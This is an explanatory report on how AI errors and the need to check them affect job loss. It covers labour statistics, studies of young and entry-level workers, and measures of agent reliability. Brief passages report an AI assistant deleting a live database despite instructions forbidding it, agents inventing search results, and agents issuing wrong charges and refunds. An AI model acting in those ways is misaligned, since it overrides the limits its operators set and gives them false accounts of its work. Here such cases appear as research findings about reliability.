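# Unreliable AI and jobs: how errors and checking slow job loss, and why its speed matters

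## What counts as job loss from AI, and where would it show up?

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems, trained on text, that produce writing, computer code and decisions in response to instructions. By late 2026 they could do much of the work in many office jobs, yet they had not caused mass layoffs in the United States. One explanation is that they make mistakes users can't predict, so someone has to check their output, and paying for that checking reduces what an employer saves by cutting staff. Forecasters disagree about how much this explains. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) traces much of the dispute to differing views on how fast AI will improve and how much obstacles such as unreliability will slow its adoption. Some jobs may also have already been lost in ways that the best-known statistics show late or not at all.

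### How LLMs go wrong

An LLM writes its reply piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. This process does not by itself ensure that a fluent sentence is true. If a customer asks about refunds, the model can describe a policy the company has never had, in the same confident wording it would use for the real one. This is usually called hallucination.

An agent is an LLM set up to carry out a task with many steps using tools. In customer service, a chatbot explains how refunds work, while an agent looks up the order, checks the policy, issues the refund, updates the record and writes to the customer. The agent can make a mistake at any step, and a supervisor who reads only the final message may miss it. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of work in simulated businesses and graded agents on the state of the company's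 records afterwards. They warn that an agent can use the right tool on the wrong order, or send the customer an acceptable reply while leaving the record unchanged.

An AI model that completes a task once may fail when given the same request again, because it usually chooses among likely continuations partly by chance. When Li and colleagues ran every task twenty times, the best model completed about two-thirds of the tasks on a single try but fewer than half on all twenty. Small changes in wording can also cause failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan".

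For an employer, the pattern of an agent's failures matters as much as their number. Suppose an agent handles 80% of enquiries correctly. If the other 20% are always refunds on split orders, the company can send those to a person and leave the rest to the agent. If the failures could occur on any enquiry, someone has to check them all, because nobody knows in advance which will be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average success rate does not distinguish between these two agents. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) concludes that an automation that works four times in five still needs supervision.

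### Tasks, jobs and exposure

A task is one piece of work, such as explaining a bill. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Customer service representatives explain bills, but they also calm angry callers, notice when many people report the same fault, and decide when to bend a rule. AI can take over some of these tasks and leave the rest.

The effect on a job then depends on which of its tasks are automated. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two occupations whose routine work computers took over during the past four decades. Employment of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their wages rose by 39%. Employment of inventory clerks rose by 175% while their wages fell by 13%. Counting the automated tasks would not have predicted either outcome. In their account, software took over the simpler accounting work, so fewer people qualified for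 what remained, while scanners and stock systems took over the harder part of inventory work, which opened the job to more people.

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work LLMs could do or speed up. Researchers often take a government list of each occupation's tasks and have people or an LLM judge whether an LLM could at least halve the time each task takes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, combined three theoretical measures with two based on actual use of the AI systems Claude and Copilot, then sorted occupations into four groups. The highest group includes customer service representatives, as TechInformed reported, along with web developers and about two hundred other occupations.

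The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects that their number will fall only from 2.67 million in 2025 to 2.52 million in 2035, or 5.3% in ten years. The agency warns that an exposure category is neither an employment forecast nor an estimate of how many workers AI will replace, so an occupation can be in the top category and still have a modest projected decline. The categories rank occupations against each other, they treat the tasks in a job as independent, and the theoretical ratings assume AI no better than that of mid-2023. The score for an occupation also varies substantially with the AI model that produces it, according to IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026).

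Displacement is the actual loss of paid work because AI does what the worker did. It can happen through a layoff or a job that an employer never fills. In the second case, the person displaced may be someone who never held the job and never learns it would have existed.

Whether exposure leads to displacement depends partly on how people use the system. In augmentation, a person does the task with AI or checks its result, as when a representative edits a reply that an LLM has drafted. In automation, AI does the task and no person checks that step, so the reply goes straight to the customer. Augmentation can also cut jobs. For example, if a company has 100 representatives who each answer 50 enquiries a day, and AI drafting raises that to 62 or 63, then 80 people can answer the same 5,000 enquiries. The other 20 keep their jobs only if customers send more enquiries or the company finds them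 other work. In Tawil's example, four checkout kiosks and one employee who oversees them replace four cashiers, so three jobs are lost even though a person still monitors the work.

Usage data separate automation from augmentation only roughly. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a classification of Claude conversations by whether the user hands over the task or works on it with the model. Conversation logs don't record the user rereading and correcting the answer afterwards, so some conversations classified as automation may be augmentation in the sense used here.

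### The routes to fewer jobs

The company with 100 representatives can get down to 80 by laying off 20 of them. It can also rely on attrition, which means workers leaving a job or occupation for reasons other than a layoff, such as quitting or retiring. If it doesn't replace the people who leave, it will reach 80 without laying anyone off. It might stop taking trainees while still hiring a few experienced people. Or it could keep all 100 and cut everyone's hours by a fifth, which removes the same amount of paid work.

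The last way AI can cause job loss is by replacing what a company sells. Suppose the company sells homework help, and students switch to a chatbot. The tutors lose their jobs because AI now does their work. The customer service representatives lose theirs too, although AI didn't take over their work. Strictly, AI displaced only the tutors, but any count of jobs lost because of AI should include both groups. No measure of customer service's exposure to AI would have captured the representatives' job losses.

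| Route | Where it registers | Where it can go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Layoff rate; unemployment, if the person looks for work; payroll headcount | The client company's figures, when the workers belong to a contractor |
| Leavers not replaced | Hiring rate; payroll headcount | Layoff rate; job openings |
| Fewer entry-level openings | Payroll records by age and occupation; unemployment, if the entrant looks for work | Layoff rate; benefit claims; totals for all ages |
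| Shorter hours | Hours worked; involuntary part-time work | Unemployment; layoff rate; most headcounts |
| Collapse of demand for a product | Layoff rate; employment in the industry | Data that follow only surviving firms; exposure scores |

The US layoff and hiring rates come from a monthly survey of about 21,000 workplaces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* explains that "layoffs and discharges" covers downsizing and closures, but also firings for misconduct and the end of seasonal jobs. The survey has no category for layoffs caused by technology. It counts contractors' staff under the firm that employs them, which matters for customer service because so much of it is contracted out. If a bank replaces an outsourced call centre with an AI agent, any resulting layoffs are recorded under the contractor, not the bank. The survey excludes the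 self-employed, so it doesn't count a freelance translator who loses clients.

Data on job openings can also mislead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* counts an opening only if the employer is actively recruiting for a job that could start within 30 days. When an employer decides that AI will do the work and withdraws the advertisement, the job drops out of the count instead of remaining as an unfilled vacancy. The survey's overview lists published breakdowns by industry, region and size of workplace but doesn't mention age or occupation, so a freeze on hiring 22-year-old representatives would appear only as part of each industry's total.

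The unemployment rate comes from a survey of about 60,000 households. People count as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have actively looked in the past four weeks, though those awaiting recall from a temporary layoff need not have looked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* explains that this includes graduates seeking a first job, whom a count of benefit claims would generally miss. It leaves out discouraged workers, who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them. It would also leave out a displaced representative who takes a training course and sends no applications, since attending a course does not count as actively looking. Someone who finds a few hours of paid work counts as employed, although the survey separately identifies people whose hours have dropped below 35 a week against their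 wishes.

Job losses from AI can also be too small to detect in the monthly unemployment estimate, which has a margin of error of about 300,000 people. Employment of customer service representatives is projected to fall by 141,800 over ten years. If that many representatives became unemployed in a single month, the change would still be within the margin of error. The survey behind the estimate asks about occupation and age, but only about a thousand of its roughly 110,000 respondents should be customer service representatives, and a small fraction of those will be in their early twenties.

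Payroll records do better here because they show who is still employed, by age and job title, however the others left. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records for 3.5 to 5 million workers from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows only firms present throughout the period, so it misses jobs lost when a company fails. It also includes only full-time workers, so someone whose hours are cut to part-time may drop out as if the job had ended. Broader counts, by contrast, can hide losses within a sector. A ProMarket article notes that an occupation can lose jobs at large firms while employment in the sector as a whole rises.

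### Why hiring can fall while layoffs stay low

Headcount changes through hires, quits and layoffs, and quits usually far outnumber layoffs. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 US employers hired workers equal to 3.4% of employment, while 2.1% of workers quit and 1% were laid off or discharged.

At those rates, a firm of 1,000 people hires 34 in a month, 21 quit and 10 lose their jobs, so headcount grows by three, leaving aside the few who retire or transfer. If hiring falls by a quarter and nothing else changes, the firm shrinks by five or six people a month, or between 6% and 7% over a year, with no change in its layoff rate. To shrink as fast with hiring unchanged, it would have to lay off 18 or 19 people a month, nearly double the original 10. Leaving a place unfilled also costs no severance pay and attracts no news coverage. Berger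 (2026), in *More hiring. More layoffs. Why you should be doing more of both*, describes American employers as holding down headcount by limiting hiring and leaving layoffs unchanged.

The burden falls on people trying to get hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a widening employment gap between young workers in more exposed and less exposed occupations, which they trace to hiring. Departure rates fell in both groups, and by at least as much in the most exposed occupations, which is the opposite of what a wave of dismissals would produce.

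A fall in hiring is weak evidence of what caused it, though. Bruce Fallick's *The “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (Cleveland Fed, 2026) argues that low hiring and low quitting continue a decline in job-changing that goes back to the early 1980s or before, with perhaps half of the decline due to an ageing and better-educated population. The St. Louis Fed's *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* attributes young workers' troubles mainly to the ordinary ups and downs of the economy, which affect new entrants first. AI may still have contributed, but the national hiring rate alone cannot establish that. Comparing work that is more and less exposed to AI, within the same age group, gives better evidence.

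Attrition can shrink an occupation only as fast as people leave it. In its projections for 2024 to 2034, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected about 341,700 openings a year for customer service representatives, all of them to replace people who change occupation or leave the labour force. That is roughly one job in eight, so employers could shrink the occupation by about an eighth in a year without layoffs. The fall now projected for the whole decade equals about five months of those openings. When hiring is weak everywhere, attrition is slower because people have fewer other jobs to move to.

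Beyond that limit, employers who want fewer representatives have to dismiss them. Whether they reach that point depends on why errors delay displacement, and on how fast displacement could happen if checking became easy or unnecessary. The pace also affects the harm. If 300,000 jobs were lost over ten years, most might be positions left unfilled. If the same number were lost in one year, many people with rent to pay could be dismissed when no one is hiring in their trade.

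## What has happened to employment so far?

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment still fell, to 4.0%, because the labour force (everyone working or looking for work) shrank by about 178,000, bringing its decline over the year to 1 million. Employers were hiring cautiously but dismissing few people, with layoffs at only 1% of employment in October.

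LLMs seem to have caused little of November's job loss. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, transportation and warehousing 13,000 and government 12,000, while manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI. Most jobs in hotels, restaurants and warehouses involve physical work that an LLM can't do. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics argued that most people who want a job already have one, which leaves few to hire, so the weak total doesn't necessarily mean that employers want fewer workers. But a shrinking labour force may partly reflect displaced workers who have given up looking.

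Researchers at the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, found no connection between measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment in their analysis of 14 October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). If LLMs were replacing office workers on a large scale, occupations exposed to AI should make up a shrinking share of all jobs, but the researchers found that changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly tracked AI's arrival.

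Like Yale, the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues reports no widespread displacement, although people often cite it as evidence that AI is destroying jobs. Employment in its sample of firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The study's evidence of harm concerns a much smaller group.

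### Young workers in exposed occupations

In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and follow workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of these workers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore describe young workers' employment in exposed occupations as 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

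About half of the 19% comes from growth in the comparison group, so it is not the share of young workers who lost a job. Some of that growth may be people who would otherwise have gone into exposed work. Exposed occupations employed about 57 of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022. An 11% fall removes about six of those jobs, and growth in other occupations adds about four, so total employment in the age group fell by about 2%. That is still a poor result, because employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11% for workers aged 35 to 40.

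Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups rose by about 10%. If demand for software or customer service had collapsed, their employment should have fallen too. The gap among young workers comes from reduced hiring rather than more departures.

A general hiring slowdown could produce some of this pattern without AI. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers first enter the labour market at 22 or later, and a slowdown would hit these new entrants hardest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at jobs that don't require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21, and found a similar divergence in both.

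The way people use AI gives another reason to suspect that it has contributed to the fall in young workers' employment. Their employment has fallen in occupations where people's use of Claude leans towards automation, but not in those where people mostly use AI as a collaborator. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations whose automation score was one standard deviation higher, and this association shrinks steadily with age. The drop for the most exposed young workers is also largest, at about 19%, in states that use Claude most for the size of their workforce, though those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms.

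Base salaries have hardly changed, and the changes differ little by workers' age or their jobs' exposure to AI. These figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs. If AI has reduced demand for young workers, employers have responded by hiring fewer of them rather than paying them less.

### What else could explain the gap

Education is the most serious rival explanation. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35% of workers hold degrees, so comparing occupations by exposure also largely means comparing graduate with non-graduate work. Before adjustment, young workers' employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halves to 9 points. In an alternative sample of firms, the adjustment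 reduces the difference from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Which figure is more accurate depends on why education matters. LLMs may be best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If so, AI should do the most damage to graduate jobs, and adjusting for education removes part of its real effect. But something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates, and the unadjusted figure would then include damage that AI didn't cause. Education can't be the whole explanation, because among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, exposed ones also lost young workers while the least exposed grew.

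Some of the divergence also began before LLMs were in wide use. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. Employment of young workers in these occupations, relative to the least exposed ones, rose by about 13 percentage points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, and had happened by November 2022. The remaining 17 took relative employment well below its 2018–2019 level, so the fall was more than a return to normal.

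Higher interest rates are a weaker explanation. Adjusting for how strongly each occupation responds to them leaves the 18-point gap almost unchanged, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. But the adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020, mostly in goods-producing industries.

The gap is also much larger in the payroll sample than in national data. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. In the payroll records, young workers' employment growth between 2022 and 2024 was about 13 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the difference was about 2 points and could have been zero. The two sources show similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points.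 They differ for education, health and public administration, where exposed occupations did worse in the payroll records but much better in the government survey.

Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain some of this disagreement. Young people who would once have joined a bank or software company may also now do office work for employers outside the payroll sample, such as small firms. That would change their prospects, but fewer jobs would have been lost than the payroll sample suggests. The 19% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to all young Americans in exposed occupations.

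Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in a short companion piece, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that their estimates have become more sensitive to technical choices when they account for changes in each firm's overall hiring. They treat the employment gap for young workers as an early warning and decline to say how much of it AI caused.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites studies that found similar declines in hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United Kingdom and the United States. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) found that in Sweden the age mix within employers had shifted without a matching fall in total demand for labour. It estimates that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations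 had fallen by 5.5% by the first half of 2025. It attributes part of the decline in job advertisements to higher interest rates.

Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, estimated only small negative effects for young workers, which could easily be due to chance. They then repeated the analysis as if AI had arrived earlier than it did. For most age groups, the false date produced larger apparent effects than the real one, so at least part of the decline in their data must come from trends already under way.

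### Comparing workers and firms that use AI

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) measured workers' actual use of AI instead of relying on exposure scores. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to government records of earnings and hours. They compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared, and did the same for workplaces. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no effect on earnings or hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%.

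A 2026 summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* reports that 43% of the Danish workers were at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and only 6% were at workplaces that banned them. Most users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. The one visible change was in which jobs people held. Adopters were somewhat more likely to have moved to a new occupation, and those who switched saw their earnings grow faster.

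Humlum and Vestergaard also found that firms adopting AI did not drive the fall in early-career jobs in exposed occupations. This directly challenges the view that AI caused the American payroll gap, because if companies were replacing trainees with chatbots, the losses should be greatest at the companies that had introduced them.

One limit of the challenge is that the comparison group had also partly adopted AI. In workplaces that took no steps to promote it, 41% of workers used chatbots anyway. AI might also reduce jobs at companies that haven't adopted it. They might stop hiring trainees because they expect AI to do the work later, or they might lose customers to a rival that uses AI. Comparing adopters with non-adopters wouldn't clearly show these losses. The records also end in December 2024, so they mostly cover workers asking chatbots for help, and not what happened once companies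 began giving whole tasks to more capable agents.

### Software jobs

A national effect should appear first in programming, because LLMs are good at it and programmers use them heavily. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, studies occupations in which programming is an important skill. Employment in these occupations has still grown since ChatGPT's release, but the paper estimates that it has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than before. Three years of that slowdown would leave employment about 9% lower than it would otherwise have been.

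Crane and Soto's main difficulty was separating a problem affecting coders from a problem affecting the industries that employ them. About 40% of coders work for firms that design computer systems for clients. If those firms lost business and cut every kind of job by 4%, coder employment there would also fall by 4%, even if the need for programming had not changed. The researchers therefore calculate how many coders there would be if coders had remained the same share of each industry's workforce. Industry trends account for some of the slowdown in coder employment, but much of it remains, which means that employers are employing fewer coders relative to their total workforce than earlier growth would have predicted.

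The newsletter AI as Normal Technology describes the 3-point estimate as a comparison with a world without AI, which is a little stronger than the method supports. The calculation removes shocks that hit whole industries, but not everything else that affected coders after November 2022. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then slowed their hiring. A US tax change in 2022 also stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software, which made programmers more expensive to employ. AI is a plausible cause of the slowdown, but it coincided with other plausible causes.

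The estimate could also miss effects in the opposite direction. Crane and Soto point out that people in other occupations may start writing code with AI, and that coders may find good jobs under other titles. Cheaper programming could eventually create enough new demand to raise employment.

### New graduates

Two studies of recent graduates seem to disagree even more sharply. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares college majors by their exposure to AI. For the most exposed graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found that recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 had not risen significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates,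 or with young people without degrees.

These results can both be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so unemployment doesn't rise, but the lower salary appears in the Census results. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison also covers all recent graduates, so it understates any harm to the most exposed majors.

Fairlie and Wu also tested whether leaving discouraged graduates out of the unemployment rate was hiding a rise. When they added those who said they wanted a job, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher but still showed no significant increase in summer 2026. A large uncounted group of discouraged graduates is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

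They did find some evidence that graduates' unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work. New staff may be harder to train when their colleagues work from home, and many jobs exposed to AI can be done remotely. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data, the gap remains after adjusting for remote work. Lambert and Schindler, who use online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the same adjustment greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment.

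### Why the studies can differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the different sizes of the groups studied. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and a little over half of them started in exposed occupations. An 11% fall in employment among that exposed group reduces total employment by about 0.6% at most. Even if AI caused all of those losses, Yale's researchers might still find no effect in the national figures.

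The studies also follow different people. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers who had jobs, while the American losses fall mainly on people employers never hired. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of workplaces could in principle detect a drop in hiring, but it ends eighteen months before the payroll data. During the last eleven of those months, the American shortfall grew from 15% to 19%.

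The studies give compatible descriptions of what happened to employment but support different explanations for it, and differences in timing and definitions do not fully resolve this disagreement. The Danish comparison and the test with a false starting date are both evidence against a large early effect of AI. However, the American gap has continued to widen and is concentrated in jobs where people use AI for automation, which supports such an effect. On balance, AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring in the United States, but by less than the 19% gap suggests.

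### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published a broader estimate. They found that the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers attribute the gap to weak hiring and say that the missing workers "aren't being laid off".

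White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, from roughly 32.6 million. The estimate of about 1.5 million missing jobs also includes 800,000 that would have been added by now if the old trend had continued. It therefore depends heavily on whether that trend was still a reasonable guide. The labour force grew for most of 2005–2019 and has recently been shrinking, so slower job growth would be likely even without AI.

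A shortage of workers can't fully explain the fall in white-collar employment, because the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. Demand for office staff in particular must have fallen. The researchers accept that AI may not have been the only cause, since higher interest rates discouraged hiring and companies had taken on unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic. A firm that hired five years' worth of analysts in two years would need to hire fewer for some time afterwards.

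Job advertisements are slightly better evidence. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. The share hardly changed across the broader economy. This fits the payroll evidence on young workers, but AI may not explain all of the drop, because some of the industries that adopted AI fastest had also overhired the most, and the average includes the boom years.

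### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Layoff announcements are poor evidence of whether AI is reducing employment, though news reports of AI job losses usually begin with them. Firms can cut staff through attrition instead, and AI as Normal Technology argues that they have reasons to do so beyond the cost of severance. Dismissals damage morale and remove staff whose knowledge of the business helps a company use AI well.

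Executives may attribute layoffs to AI before it has made them possible. In a survey of executives that *Harvard Business Review* published in January 2026, 21% reported large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% reported large cuts after implementing it. The anticipatory cuts are real job losses, but they reflect what managers expect from AI, and a company that finds its systems less reliable than it hoped may have to hire again.

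Official layoff notices may also misstate AI's role. New York State asks employers who report a mass layoff to tick a box if AI or other automation contributed. A company might leave the box empty to avoid criticism, while telling investors that AI has made it more efficient. Investors would probably rather hear that than learn that sales fell or managers hired too many people. The state has no simple way to check either account.

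Workers' own reports suggest that few have lost jobs to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a summer 2026 survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to it. Workers can be wrong about why they were dismissed, and 3% of this sample is fewer than 40 people.

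If employers had dismissed workers at October 2026's rate of 1% a month since the start of 2023, total dismissals by the time of the survey would equal about 43% of employment. If everyone in the 3% was right that AI caused their job loss, and each had lost one job, AI would account for roughly one dismissal in fourteen. The survey couldn't count people who failed to get a first job because of AI.

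Hyman and colleagues studied unemployment insurance claims in California and found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers exposed to AI, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. California has an unusual concentration of technology companies, so this pattern may be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere or may reflect the troubles of one industry.

### Whether mistakes explain the small effects

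None of these studies can establish that unreliability, and the checking it requires, has kept job losses small, because payroll records would look the same under other explanations. Employment would also hold up if AI worked well and customers bought more of the products it made cheaper. It would hold up for a while if AI worked well but companies were slow to reorganise or preferred to wait for workers to leave.

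Even the contrast between younger and older workers has more than one possible explanation. Employers may be keeping experienced staff because those workers can spot AI mistakes that a trainee would miss. Or experienced staff may do things that AI can't do at all, such as calming a difficult client, which would protect their jobs even if AI's answers were always right. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over routine entry-level tasks whose results are easy to check, but their data don't measure how easy checking is.

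The Danish survey comes closer, because it covered the new tasks that AI had given workers. About 35% of those tasks involved reviewing AI output or checking that it complied with rules, according to the 2026 summary. Workers were therefore spending time on checking, but the survey doesn't show whether their employers would have cut jobs if that work had been unnecessary.

A better test would compare occupations that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how hard its mistakes are to find. If unreliability is slowing job loss, employment should fall first where mistakes are rare, obvious or harmless, and last where someone has to redo much of the work to find the errors. This comparison requires data on how often AI fails at real tasks and how much time people spend catching the failures, which employment records don't contain.

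## How unreliable are current models at real work?

Developers usually test an AI model on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and publish the share of tasks it completed. That share doesn't show which tasks the model failed or how serious the failures were. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant, made by the company Replit, that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A benchmark could record that as one failed task, just as it would if the assistant had formatted a date wrongly.

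### Four kinds of unreliability

Rabanser and colleagues borrow their definition of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. Its four dimensions are consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures.

Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats the same task. Let q be the share of repeated attempts at one task that succeed. The agent's outcome consistency is the average, over all tasks, of:

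(2q − 1)²

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each attempt five kinds of refund request, five times each. Agent A always gets three kinds right and always gets the other two wrong. Agent B gets each kind right three times out of five. Both have a success rate of 60%, but A's consistency is 1 and B's is (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. With B, two customers with identical claims can get opposite answers, which could lead to complaints and perhaps lawsuits. An agent that fails every time also has a consistency of 1, so the measure is only useful alongside the success rate.

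Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources on each run. An agent that costs fifty times as much on one run as on the next is hard to budget for, even if both runs succeed.

Robustness is whether performance holds up when conditions change. The score is the success rate under the new conditions divided by the usual success rate, so an agent that drops from 80% to 60% when customers reword their requests scores 0.75. The change can also be technical, such as a search service that stops responding. A robust agent tries again or uses another service, while a brittle one may report that there were no results, or make some up.

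Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination, and an agent can have one without the other. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor choose which answers to check. Discrimination is therefore more valuable to an employer who wants to check less.

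Severity is how much harm the failures do. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of their overall score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

### Reliability has risen less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random and, after each agent finished, asked how confident it was.

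Over those two years the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended.

Some dimensions improved more than others. Most agents handled broken tools and changed data formats well, but many still had trouble with reworded instructions. Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Outcome consistency stayed low in every model, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Discrimination improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. So progress was weakest in getting the same result each time and giving a usable warning of failure, the two properties that would do most to reduce checking.

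The study's customer service results rest on only 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Its overall score also counts whether an agent takes the same steps each time, which doesn't matter to a customer waiting for a refund, so the low outcome consistency is stronger evidence than the flat overall score. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. The twenty-run tests by Li and colleagues found the same gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time.

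As models improve, their accuracy on a fixed, routine task could come close enough to 100% that the remaining inconsistency hardly matters, even while the same models are erratic on harder work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that rising accuracy won't make models reliable by itself, because accuracy guarantees consistency only when it is perfect, and models will stay well short of that as researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. This argument applies better to benchmarks than to jobs, since an airline's refund requests, for example, don't get harder as models improve.

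### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures progress differently, by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. The horizon indicates how difficult the task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

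Models that succeed half the time can have very different patterns of success and failure. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. If it solved each task in that last third on half of its attempts, its outcome consistency would be about 0.67, well above agent B's but well below agent A's.

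Employers need success rates higher than 50%. METR fits a curve to each model's results, and the horizon at any success rate q follows from it:

horizon at q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, q is the success rate, and b is the slope of the curve, or how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has h = 16 hours and b = 1. For 80% success, 1/q − 1 is 0.25, so the horizon is 4 hours. For 99% success, 1/q − 1 is 1/99, so the horizon is about 10 minutes.

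| Success rate | Horizon if b = 1 | Horizon if b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours | 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes | about 1 hour |
| 99% | about 10 minutes | about 3 minutes |

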